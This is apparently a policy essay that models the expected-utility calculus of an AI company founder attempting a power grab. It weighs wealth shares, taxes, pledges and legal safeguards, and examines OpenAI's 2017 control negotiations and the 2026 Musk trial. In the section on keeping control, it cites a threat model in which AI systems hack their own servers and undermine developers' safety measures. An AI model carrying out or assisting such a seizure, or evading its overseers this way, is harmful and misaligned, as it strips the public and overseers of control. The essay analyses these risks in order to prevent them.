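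Risking a good future for a tiny chance of a vast one also seems suspicious. Forethought's *The Saturation View* calls this fanaticism and lists it among the major problems with adding up wellbeing. If failure does no damage, a total utilitarian with one ten-billionth of the world's resources should attempt to take over the world whenever the chance of success exceeds one in ten billion. But at such low odds, even slight damage from failure can make the attempt not worthwhile. With *q* at 0.1 and *d* at one millionth, the break-even chance rises about 10,000-fold, to roughly one in a million. The fanaticism objection has much less force against a founder with a 10 percent chance of success, since people often reasonably act on chances like that.

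### Dividing the galaxies by agreement

A linear founder may be able to get most of what they want by trading for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin that shows Julius Caesar. He can buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money. Similarly, environmentalists could keep the Earth untouched, and others with modest wants could have the rest of the Milky Way, while utilitarians settled everything beyond it.

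Differences in patience would help too. People alive today want resources they can use soon, while someone who wants only the largest total may not mind waiting millions of years for a distant galaxy.

Every increase in a linear founder's share raises their break-even chance. Suppose 1,000 people each own a thousandth of all resources. The people with modest wants trade their distant galaxies for slightly more resources nearby, and the people with linear values divide the distant galaxies equally. The last column assumes that a founder whose attempt fails loses their share, but that the failure does no other damage.

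| People with linear values, out of 1,000 | Share each has after the trade | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A single utilitarian among people with modest wants gets almost everything and has no reason to gamble. If all 1,000 people have linear values, trade leaves the founder with the same 0.1 percent as before.

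The parties would need to agree before settlers leave. Forethought warns that the default may be "seizers keepers", where whichever country or company takes resources first keeps them indefinitely. Once settlers have left, distance would make an agreement hard to enforce. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* shows that if settlers expand at about 26 percent of the speed of light, half of the volume they eventually occupy will be too far away for them to send a signal home, so no court on Earth would learn if settlers there broke the agreement. The parties might have to build the terms into the AI systems that travel with the settlers, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think that superintelligent AI could make contracts iron-clad. A sole ruler would have the same difficulty controlling galaxies that could never report back.

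### When agreement isn't enough

Two people with linear values usually have little to gain from trading with each other. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Annie and Bob both value worship but disagree about which god to worship, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie agrees with Bob more than with Claudia, but she has more to gain from a deal with Claudia, because nobody can worship both gods at once.

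Some people with linear views can still share resources. One person might want minds to be blissful and another might want them to be wise. Each might consider minds that are both blissful and wise 80 percent as good as the minds they would have created alone. If they use all the resources to create such minds, each gets 80 percent of what they want, compared with 50 percent if they divide the resources equally.

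People may also share a weaker concern. Suppose 1,000 people each value a unit spent on preventing disease at a hundredth of a unit spent on their own project. None of them would contribute alone. But if they all agree to give up one unit, 1,000 units go to disease prevention, which each person values as much as ten units spent on their own project.

More people may come to have linear values as they get richer, because their modest wants are already satisfied. Others may adopt such values after long reflection with the help of AI. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that altruists will be ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in 100 is altruistic, only one in ten of those competing for distant galaxies would be an altruist. The rest might want the galaxies for collections, monuments or an ideology. In the table, raising the number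 of linear owners from 10 to 100 lowers the founder's break-even chance from 10 percent to 1 percent, so an agreement is likely to restrain the founder most if people make it early.

Threats are a more serious problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob is likely to be worse off than if Alice had never been there. Many people think bad things matter more than good ones. If they're right, a few carried-out threats could destroy most of the future's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats, so they may lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. Neither author is confident that any legal system could reliably prevent this.

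A founder could treat the danger of threats as a reason to seize power, since a sole ruler would have no rivals left to extort them. If the founder expected carried-out threats to make other people's use of resources worth −0.2 per unit, and expected a failed attempt to do 0.05 of damage, the attempt would break even at about a 4 percent chance of success.

But how good a world with one ruler is depends on that ruler's values, and Moorhouse and MacAskill count concentrated power as another obstacle to a good future. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the right values and wants distant galaxies, and another one in 10,000 wants them for something worthless. A ruler chosen at random would have a one in 10,000 chance of having the right values. If a million people shared power instead, about 100 would have the right values and about 100 would want the galaxies for something worthless, so the people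 with the right values could get around half of the distant galaxies. Most founders probably believe they have the right values, but at these odds most of them must be wrong.

### Sharing resources with digital minds

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that some digital minds (conscious AI systems) could be "super-beneficiaries", which turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than people can. Digital minds could multiply quickly by copying, think thousands of times faster than humans, and enjoy pleasures that didn't fade with boredom. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. Under a simple form of utilitarianism, humans should then give these minds everything and, once no longer useful, die out.

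Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: all resources go to humans, all go to super-beneficiaries, or super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent and humans get 0.01 percent. To a total utilitarian, the third policy is about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it at least 90 percent as good as keeping everything.

A 0.01 percent share would satisfy humans only if total wealth were enormous. In the automated economy of 10¹⁶ watts that Shulman describes elsewhere, that share would be 10¹² watts, far less than humanity uses today. It becomes extremely generous only if people settle space, since 0.01 percent of 20 billion galaxies is two million.

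A total utilitarian founder under this compromise would have almost nothing to gain from a power grab. If a failed attempt would return all resources to humans with no interest in digital minds, the founder would need about a 99.99 percent chance of success to break even. If the compromise would survive a failed attempt, the founder would lose hardly anything by trying.

Shulman and Bostrom think the greater challenge is to keep such an arrangement stable. Digital minds could soon outnumber humans, and with equal votes they would control taxes and property law. If every new mind had a right to the same basic income, the payments would eventually fall below what a human needs to live. Governments could limit copying, for example by requiring anyone who creates a mind to set aside money for its support, or by making people share their vote with their copies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that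 we would probably accept similar limits for humans if people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste.

They also consider creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the agreement. This might keep humans safe, but it's ethically doubtful to design someone's preferences so that they consent to their position. It would also give great power to whoever designed those preferences, who could be the founder the agreement is supposed to restrain.

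## How secure the share would have to be

Humans could live very well on 0.01 percent of 20 billion galaxies, but only if the digital minds that held the rest kept to the agreement. A founder's share also depends on others, because it consists of company stock, which is worth something only while companies, courts and governments honour it. If they might stop, keeping the share is a gamble too, and sole control looks better.

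### Ways to lose a share

A rival could seize power first and take the founder's share. The founder could also lose some or all of it without a coup, often through ordinary law.

Governments can tax the share. In November 2026 California voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. Voters rejected it, with 52 percent against, after opponents outspent supporters ten to one, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire wealth tax* cites a Stanford study which found that billionaires who left before the result took about $540 billion, or 30 percent of the state's billionaire wealth, out of reach of the tax. Moving away wouldn't help much to avoid a national tax on data centres.

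But a founder with satiable wants could afford very heavy taxes. Someone who receives $100 trillion a year and has no use for more than $1 billion would still have enough after a 99.999 percent tax. Taxes matter somewhat more to the logarithmic founder, who falls to $10,000 a year if an attempt at sole control fails. If a sole ruler would pay no tax, a 50 percent tax on the share lowers this founder's break-even chance of success from 77 percent to 75 percent, and a 99 percent tax lowers it to 62 percent.

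Nationalisation takes control from a company's owners as well as money. Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in shares, on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. As Fortune (2026) describes the bill, a public fund would hold the shares, and the government could use their votes and an equal number of board seats to block decisions it considered harmful. Public ownership has been raised on the right too. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that President Trump said the government might take direct stakes in the same three companies.

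A share can also shrink less dramatically, through dilution. When a company issues new shares, each old share represents a smaller part of it. In Anthropic's first sale of stock to the public, in November 2026, each of its seven founders was due to go from about 3.6 percent of the main class of stock to 3.2 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Only about 0.05 percentage points of that drop came from founders selling their own shares. Ten more reductions of the same proportion would leave each founder with about 1 percent. That 1 percent could still be worth far more than the original 3.6 percent if the company used the new money to grow.

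A founder can also lose their job while keeping all their shares. In an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect the directors and can remove them, as Anthropic explains in an account of its own structure. At Anthropic, a Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders jointly control 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, but Financial Express notes that each founder has one vote on how to use that block, so four could outvote the other three. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the rules as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them, and as giving the trust control once enough founders leave.

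Rules like these help prevent power grabs because they let other people dismiss a leader who seems to be planning one. But a founder who mainly wants to keep running the company may see the same rules as a threat to what they already have.

The founder would lose the share most completely if property law stopped working. The claim to part of the economy would still be valid, but nobody would enforce it. This could happen if owners no longer mattered to production or to whoever controlled the army and police.

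### The break-even chance for an uncertain share

Suppose a founder's wants are fully satiable. Full satisfaction is worth 1 and a failed attempt at sole control is worth 0. Let *g* be the probability that others honour the share to the extent that the founder keeps enough of it to be fully satisfied. This founder can lose most of the share without noticing, so enough may be much less than the whole. If others don't honour the share, the founder is left with a life worth *ℓ*.

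Keeping the share then has an expected utility of *g·1 + (1 − g)·ℓ*. Because sole control is worth 1 and failure 0, the expected utility of an attempt is simply its chance of success. The break-even chance is therefore:

p* = g + (1 − g)ℓ

If the share is certain, *g* is 1 and, as before, the founder should never make the attempt. If *g* is 0.9, the break-even chance is 90 percent when the founder would have nothing without the share, and 98 percent when they would still have a good ordinary life, worth 0.8.

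| Chance that others honour the share | Nothing left otherwise (ℓ = 0) | A hard life (ℓ = 0.5) | A good ordinary life (ℓ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 55% | 82% |

A founder who has a 50 percent chance of keeping their fortune, but can rely on a good ordinary life either way, has as much reason for caution as one who has a 90 percent chance of keeping it and nothing to fall back on. So a dependable minimum can do more to discourage a power grab than better protection for large fortunes, especially when those fortunes are insecure.

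A minimum is also much cheaper, since a comfortable income for everyone would take less than 1 percent of output after 1,000-fold growth. And it would reach the employees, officers and rival executives whom a plotter might try to recruit, most of whom have no fortune to protect.

Like universal abundance, though, an unconditional minimum makes failure less bad. If people who try to seize power and fail also receive it, the founder loses *g(1 − ℓ)* by failing, and sole control is better than failure by *1 − ℓ*. The break-even chance is then just *g*, as if there were no minimum. But society can make failure worse than an ordinary life without letting failed plotters starve. If a prisoner's life is worth 0.3 and an ordinary life 0.8, the break-even chance at *g* = 0.9 is still 97 percent.

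None of this makes much difference to a founder with linear values, who sees a comfortable life as worth almost nothing compared with the whole economy. If that founder has a 90 percent chance of keeping a 0.1 percent share, the break-even chance of sole control is 0.09 percent, instead of 0.1 percent when the share is guaranteed.

### Keeping control after a seizure

Sole control isn't guaranteed either. The chance of success in these calculations has to be the chance of gaining control and then keeping it. A founder with a 95 percent chance of gaining control and a 90 percent chance of keeping it has an 86 percent chance of both. If the founder's break-even chance is 90 percent, the plan isn't good enough. (This treats losing control later as no better than failing at once, which is a little harsh, since the founder would get to rule for a while.)

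A new ruler could be betrayed by the people who helped them take control. If the ruler depends on five associates and each has a 95 percent chance of staying loyal, the chance that all five do is only 77 percent. Contracts can't help much, because no court can enforce a promise against someone with sole control. The associates know this, which gives them a reason to turn on the ruler first.

A founder could replace most of those associates with AI systems, but would then have to control the systems. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, cites Gans's argument about an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI might not try to take all resources, because it would have to delegate some of the work to other AIs and might be unable to control them. The founder's problem is worse, because the systems doing the work would probably be far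 more capable than the founder.

Carl Shulman told 80,000 Hours that AI takeover becomes a real threat at about the point where AI can automate its own improvement. In that period, he said, AI systems might hack the servers they run on and undermine their developers' safety measures. A founder would need these same systems for a power grab, and so would have to trust them with everything when it was hardest to know whether they were safe to rely on.

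But disobedient AI could destroy the share as well. If AI systems had a 10 percent chance of taking everything whatever the founder did, both options would lose a tenth of their value and the break-even chance wouldn't change. Only the extra risk created by a power grab counts against attempting one. A grab probably would add some risk, because a founder with a secret plan couldn't let colleagues or outside auditors check whom the systems really obeyed. Suppose secrecy raises the risk from 10 to 20 percent. For a founder with a *g* of 0.9 and nothing to fall back on, the share is worth 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, while sole control is worth only 0.8. This founder should keep the share even if the seizure itself were certain to succeed.

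The comparison changes for someone who expects to live for a very long time. If the founder has a 1 percent chance each year of losing the share and everything else, the share will last 100 years on average. If a ruler's chance of losing everything were 0.5 percent a year, sole control would last 200 years on average. Both would fully satisfy the founder's wants, but sole control would do so for twice as long, so an attempt to seize it would break even at a 50 percent chance of success. If rulers instead lost power at 2 percent a year, sole control would last 50 years on average, and even an attempt that was certain to succeed would be a mistake.

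### What could make shares credible

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, developed one of the best-known proposals for spreading the gains from AI. As a shorter 2019 paper of the same name defines the clause, an AI company commits in advance to donate a significant part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. For example, a company might promise half of all profits above $1 trillion a year. It would owe nothing in an ordinary year and $1 trillion in a year when it made $3 trillion. Companies have less reason to resist such a promise before anyone knows who will make these profits, or whether anyone will.

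No AI company seems to have adopted a clause in that form. The closest thing in 2026 is Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds about 5 percent of the company's shares. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*, puts the value of those shares at roughly $74 billion shortly after the stock began trading. The fund can receive another 2 percent of shares for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). If each 50 percent rise is measured from the previous one, 1,000-fold growth would bring 17 additions, or 34 percent of the company.

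That formula is generous, and like a windfall clause, it gives the public more as the company grows. But nobody could count on such a fund for their minimum income, because Anthropic's board can decide against any of the additions, and the fund is a company that Anthropic owns. When Anthropic announced the fund, Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reported that AI companies hadn't settled how their plans would work or who would choose the beneficiaries.

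The founders' personal pledges to give away 80 percent of their stock are weaker still. Faisal reports that the company calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that promise to balance profit with the public good. Experts quoted in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think this form leaves the company wide freedom to decide how to measure whether it benefits society.

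Public funds that own AI stock could provide a firmer claim, and some already exist. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) describes investments in OpenAI and Anthropic by MGX, an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth. Singapore's state investor GIC has invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. These investments may benefit people in Abu Dhabi and Singapore, but they don't benefit most of the world.

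American plans were less advanced. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of a 5 percent government stake, worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 per American. Tom's Hardware reports that the talks were early, that a deal might require an act of Congress, and that no other AI company had indicated it would take part. Anthropic's policy proposals also mention sovereign wealth funds, equity sharing and basic income, but Fortune explains that these are responses to an "unprecedented" level of economic disruption that hasn't arrived.

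Even an established fund doesn't guarantee a steady income. Alaska has long paid its residents a dividend from a fund built on oil money. According to figures in Senator Sanders's bill, the dividend was $3,284 per person in 2022 but $1,000 in 2025. A dependable income would need a fixed minimum payment, or reserves large enough to cover bad years.

Public ownership could protect founders as well as the public. If most voters received dividends from AI companies, a government that cancelled the shares would be taking money from its own supporters. Suppose a founder with satiable wants gives up half their stock, and this raises the chance of keeping the rest from 90 to 95 percent. The founder loses nothing they would have used and is safer. A founder who valued every share equally would think it a terrible deal. Companies may have more immediate reasons for offering stakes. Zuckerman (2026),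 in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that they may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

Taxes can have the same double effect. Growiec and colleagues compare many ways to redistribute the gains from advanced AI and conclude that the most promising are giving everyone capital and paying a basic income from taxes on capital. Taxes on wages would raise little once wages were a tiny part of the economy. A dependable minimum would therefore have to come largely from fortunes like the founder's, so a founder who fought every tax on capital might make their own position less safe.

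Constitutional rules can protect shares more directly. On the day Californians rejected the billionaire tax, they narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans the state from introducing new taxes on financial assets. Legislators can't override it, but voters could repeal it, and it doesn't bind the federal government. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property, but courts don't usually treat a tax as a taking. It's hard to predict whether they would accept a tax as unusual as the one Sanders proposes.

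Courts still restrained the government in 2026. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a federal ruling in August that the Department of War had unlawfully retaliated when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The ruling is encouraging for founders who rely on the law, but it shows only that officials obey courts while the government depends on human staff and voters. No company or constitution has yet given the whole population an enforceable claim on AI wealth.

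### Whether ownership would survive advanced AI

Some people expect capital to matter more than ever after AI replaces human workers. Today it is surprisingly hard to buy results with money, because talented people are scarce, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work on someone else's project. Jeff Bezos had billions when he started the rocket company Blue Origin, two years before SpaceX, yet SpaceX has far outperformed it. With advanced AI, an owner could copy the best engineer onto as many chips as they could afford. Newcomers with talent but no money would lose their main advantage, and people who started rich would stay ahead.

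They also expect prices and markets to survive. The economy will be finite however large it becomes, so people or AI systems will still have to decide who gets what, and prices help them do it unless one system plans everything. They also think voters are unlikely to redistribute most of the wealth. Large falls in inequality have mainly followed wars, revolutions, epidemics and the collapse of states.

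This is a good argument that capital would be useful, but a much weaker one that today's owners would keep it. Workers lose their bargaining power in this future because nobody needs them, but nobody needs shareholders either. If a government with an army of robots confiscated the founder's data centres, the machines would keep running.

Owners can reply that the law already protects many people who produce nothing. Pensioners live on their investments, and governments seldom confiscate those investments, partly because taking one group's property would frighten every other owner. But pensioners can vote, and workers support pensioners' rights partly because they expect to retire themselves. AI systems have no such expectation, and even if they needed property law to trade with one another, they might exclude humans from its protection.

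Thompson is more optimistic, even about a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for people. In his model, the AI needs zinc that humans own, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. Stealing is cheaper if it goes unpunished, but the AI will buy if it expects humans to punish theft. Humans will punish theft when they would lose less by doing so than by losing the zinc.

Thompson finds three other restraints on an AI that humans are too weak to punish. People might be able to flee to a rival AI, which gives the first one a reason not to take too much. If there is no rival, a patient AI will leave people enough to keep producing so that it can take more later. And people can refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless the AI pays in advance. He concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that humans can't punish or escape and that cares little about the future.

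These three restraints work only while humans make something the AI wants, which they may do for a while, but not after full automation. An AI that could mine and refine its own zinc would lose nothing if people fled or stopped work. Punishment would then be the only restraint left in the model, and humans could punish the AI only if they, or other AI systems that obeyed them, still controlled enough force. A founder's shares would be secure as long as the systems guarding the data centres obeyed the law.

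Founders also have a stronger motive to seize power if they fear that their government will take their shares than if they fear that AI systems will. An AI that disregarded a shareholder's claims would probably disregard a ruler's orders too, so this danger gives the founder little reason to prefer sole control. Confiscation by a government would threaten the founder only as a shareholder. If the founder has nothing to fall back on, a 20 percent chance of confiscation lowers their break-even chance to 80 percent, whereas a 20 percent chance that AI systems take everything from shareholders and rulers alike leaves it unchanged.

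## What AI company leaders have said and done about wealth and control

A founder might try to seize power out of fear of confiscation, to fund a cause that can always use more money, or from a love of giving orders. Emails, court testimony and contracts offer some evidence about which of these motives company leaders have. Most of this evidence concerns ordinary business control, and much of it comes from opposing parties in a lawsuit.

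In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Tom Davidson said he didn't expect that anyone was planning a coup and would "be very surprised" if they were. He described a more gradual process, in which a person wants to lead the most important AI project, then wants to stop others from interfering with it or misusing AI, and keeps gaining power. He told 80,000 Hours that the most realistic danger is a leader who takes whatever step best serves the next goal. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, puts Davidson's estimate of the chance of an AI-enabled coup at roughly 10 percent over 30 years.

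### The 2017 negotiations at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with Elon Musk as its main funder. In 2017 its leaders decided they would need billions of dollars for computing and began to negotiate with Musk over a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published many of the messages from these negotiations while Musk was suing it, and chose which ones to include.

In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, who passed messages between the two sides, wrote that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 percent. According to OpenAI, Musk said on a call that he didn't care about equity for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

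Taken literally, that is a satiable preference with a very high satiation point. It explains wanting a majority stake only if Musk expected the company to stay fairly small. A 55 percent stake would have been worth $80 billion once the company was worth about $145 billion. Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026) reports that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in 2026, when a 9.4 percent stake would have been enough to reach that sum. Musk's fortune was by then $657 billion, according to Daily Tribune's *Brockman reveals nearly $30-billion stake in OpenAI amid Musk lawsuit* (2026), about eight times the amount he had named. But to spend it, he would have to sell shares and give up some control of his companies. A city on Mars could also cost far more than $80 billion, or always have a use for more money.

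Musk's proposal for the board suggests that his desire for control was also limited. He would appoint four directors, and ordinary shareholders would elect three others, initially Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly. On a board of 16 he would have 25 percent of the influence, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that if everyone else they had asked to join the board was against them, they should probably lose.

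Musk's control would have fallen to a quarter only if he had let it. The same email required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new one, so any two of his four appointees could have kept the board at seven, where he had a majority. The email therefore doesn't show that he would have settled for a quarter, so it isn't evidence that he didn't always want more control.

Brockman and Sutskever objected a week later, in an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* also reports. He had said he didn't want such control, but they thought the negotiation had shown it was extremely important to him. For example, he had said he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know he was in charge.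 That sounds like a desire for rank, though a company with one obvious boss may also be easier to run.

Fear of a rival is another possible motive. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they and Musk were worried that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". This is evidence of their fears, not of what Hassabis wanted. Seeking control out of such fear would be the motive Hobbes described, seeking power to protect what one has.

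The email also complicates the argument about satisfied founders, which predicts that people who are content with a share will support rules against anyone taking everything. Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they hadn't pressed Musk on control because they had thought their equity was "good enough, so why worry?" They very nearly agreed to give him control, because resisting would have put their partnership with him at risk and the danger seemed remote. Being satisfied made them slow to deny control to someone else, even though it also kept them from seeking it themselves.

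Nine minutes after they sent the email, Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying. He left the board in 2018. OpenAI says that it later offered him equity several times and that he declined. Turning down free shares suggests that money was not his main aim, though he may have thought the shares were worth very little, since he had told OpenAI in December 2018 that its chance of being relevant without dramatic changes was zero.

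### What the trial added

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in California in the spring of 2026. Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, testified that Musk had first asked for 90 percent of the equity and always insisted on a majority. He said Musk wanted "total control" at first and promised to reduce it over time (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Altman said he was uncomfortable because Musk wouldn't put that promise in a contract (Japan Today, *Musk 'wanted 90%' of OpenAI, Altman says in high-stakes trial*).

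Altman also recalled the co-founders asking what would happen to control of the company if Musk died. Musk answered that he hadn't thought about it much, but that maybe it would pass to his children. He may have wanted to keep control in the family, or he may have been making an offhand remark about how shares normally pass to heirs.

Sutskever gave a more practical explanation of Musk's demands, testifying that Musk wanted control because he felt his other businesses had suffered when he gave some of it up, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk made 'hair-raising' demands for control of OpenAI, Sam Altman testifies* (2026). If so, Musk wanted control in order to run a company well, and he might have accepted less of it in a company he trusted others to run, but a guaranteed income would have been a poor substitute for it.

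Musk presented himself as the one trying to keep AI out of the wrong hands. Geo News' *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* (2026) quotes his testimony that an untrustworthy person in charge of AI would be a danger to the whole world. According to Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup*, he asked the court to remove Altman and to order payments of up to $180 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit parent rather than to himself. This is consistent with a moral motive, but also with a wish to weaken a competitor, which is how OpenAI described the suit. In February 2025, a group led by Musk's own AI company, xAI, made a formal offer to take over OpenAI.

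The jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Its role was only advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. Because the claims came too late, neither the jury nor the judge had to decide what anyone had wanted in 2017.

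Musk's lawyers were just as interested in the motives of Brockman, OpenAI's president. In a 2017 journal entry, he had asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" By the time of the trial, his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, though he had invested none of his own money. He testified that compensation was secondary to the mission. The Indian Express's *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties* adds that he had once planned to donate $100,000 to OpenAI's nonprofit but never did.

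A round target like $1 billion suggests that he had some idea of how much would be enough. But he might have raised the target once he reached it, like the millionaires who told researchers they needed several times their current wealth to be perfectly happy. He kept working after his wealth reached thirty times the target, but this could be because he believes in the mission, enjoys the job or wants still more. He could act on any of those motives without risking what he has. The missing donation is weak evidence too, since people forget small pledges for many reasons.

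### Musk's robot army

On Tesla's earnings call in October 2025, Musk said he didn't feel comfortable building a "robot army" unless he had a strong influence over it. Tesla was developing humanoid robots, mainly to do ordinary work. Its shareholders were about to vote on a pay plan that could greatly increase his stake, and they approved it the following month.

Musk asked for only limited control, although the remark sounds like an appetite for power over others. In January 2024 he had written that he wanted about 25 percent of Tesla's votes, enough to be influential but not so much that others couldn't overturn him. He had called the same fraction his minimum comfort level at OpenAI more than six years earlier. He also said he feared shareholders might remove him after he had built the robots, which suggests he wanted to protect his position, though he had an obvious reason to stress that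 fear just before a vote on his pay.

A quarter of the votes can still give a shareholder a lot of influence, though. If the owners of 60 percent of the other shares vote, a shareholder with 25 percent needs only about 22 percent of the other votes cast to win. That person could usually get their way and still truthfully say that others could overrule them.

### Altman's missing shares

Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and he received none when the company restructured in October 2025. He is rich from other investments, but OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman is richer, with a fortune of $25.5 billion, according to Park (2026) in *Chi è Greg Brockman, il cofondatore di OpenAI*.

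Altman's decision to forgo such a large stake suggests that more money isn't the main thing he wants from OpenAI. He may already have enough, care more about the mission, or value the trust that a leader without shares can gain. Or he may care about the position itself. In "Honest Thoughts", Brockman and Sutskever told him that they didn't understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and asked how AGI connected to his political goals. Altman testified that he was then considering running for governor of California. But a governor answers to courts and voters, so wanting that office isn't evidence of wanting sole control.

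A leader without company shares may also have less reason for caution. Suppose a leader with logarithmic wants would have $100,000 trillion a year after gaining sole control, but only $10,000 a year after a failed attempt. If the leader's shares in the company guaranteed $100 trillion a year, the attempt would need a 77 percent chance of success to break even. If the leader instead had $1 billion a year from other investments, it would need only 38 percent. Refusing equity may well be unselfish, but it removes the guaranteed share that is supposed to make a power grab unattractive. A leader whose wants would be fully met by well under $1 billion a year would be equally cautious either way.

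Altman has repeatedly written that nobody should control AI alone. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he called for superintelligence that is cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". In an April 2026 blog post, written after an attack on his home, he compared the wish to be the one who controls AGI to Tolkien's ring of power and argued for sharing the technology so that nobody has the ring.

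Statements like these are easy to make, so the 2017 emails are better evidence. In them, Brockman and Sutskever credited Altman with refusing to give way on long-term control of AGI when they had been ready to ignore the issue. He risked losing Musk's funding by doing so, but it was also in his interest, since he and Musk were competing to lead the company.

Evidence from Sam Altman's time in charge is less favourable. OpenAI's board removed him in 2023, and he returned within days. Gold and Delouya report that former board members and executives testified about his resistance to the board's oversight and his alleged dishonesty with senior leaders. A chief executive might resist a board because he loves control or because he thinks the board is wrong about the business. In either case, a rule that lets others dismiss a leader is useful only if the dismissal lasts.

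### Pledges to give wealth away

Dario Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. The title of Faisal's article about the pledges gives a figure of $112 billion. If that is what they are worth, the seven founders would keep about $28 billion, or $4 billion each. Billionaires generally give away only a small part of their income, so these founders seem unusually ready to treat their personal wants as satiable. But Anthropic calls the pledges revocable, and they may help the company recruit idealistic staff and reassure the public.

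Even if every founder keeps the promise, it isn't clear how much the pledges should reassure us. A pledge to give away 80 percent of a fortune is evidence against greed, but it doesn't show whether the founder's cause is satiable, as curing the main infectious diseases might be, or could always use more money.

The pledges also cover wealth, not voting power, so they wouldn't necessarily reduce the founders' influence. Amodei said on *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that nobody had elected him or Altman, and that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and people making decisions about AI. This suggests he has scruples about power, but the remarks also support his case for regulating the industry, which some competitors oppose.

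### A satiation point in a contract

OpenAI once limited by contract how much its investors could gain. When it created its for-profit arm in March 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower caps for later investors. Any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

The cap gave investors the same incentives as a person with a satiation point. Suppose the company is already valuable enough to pay an investor the full $1 billion, and could gamble everything on becoming ten times as valuable. With the cap, the investor gains nothing if the gamble succeeds, so they should oppose it if it could fail. Without the cap, success would pay them $10 billion, so they should support it if the chance of success is above 10 percent.

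For an investor whose stake is still worth only $400 million, however, success would raise the return to $1 billion under the cap, so they would break even at a 40 percent chance of success. A cap of 100 times the investment is also high. Microsoft's $13 billion investment had grown more than tenfold by the time of the trial, which would still have been well below a 100-fold cap.

*The Economist* reported in 2023 that the cap on returns would also rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold cap becomes a 1,000-fold cap in under 13 years. If the economy also grew by 20 percent a year, the capped returns would never shrink as a share of it.

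In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares, which have no maximum return. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The table compares the two arrangements, assuming the capped claims would have totaled $1 trillion. The last column leaves out the extra shares and any later dilution.

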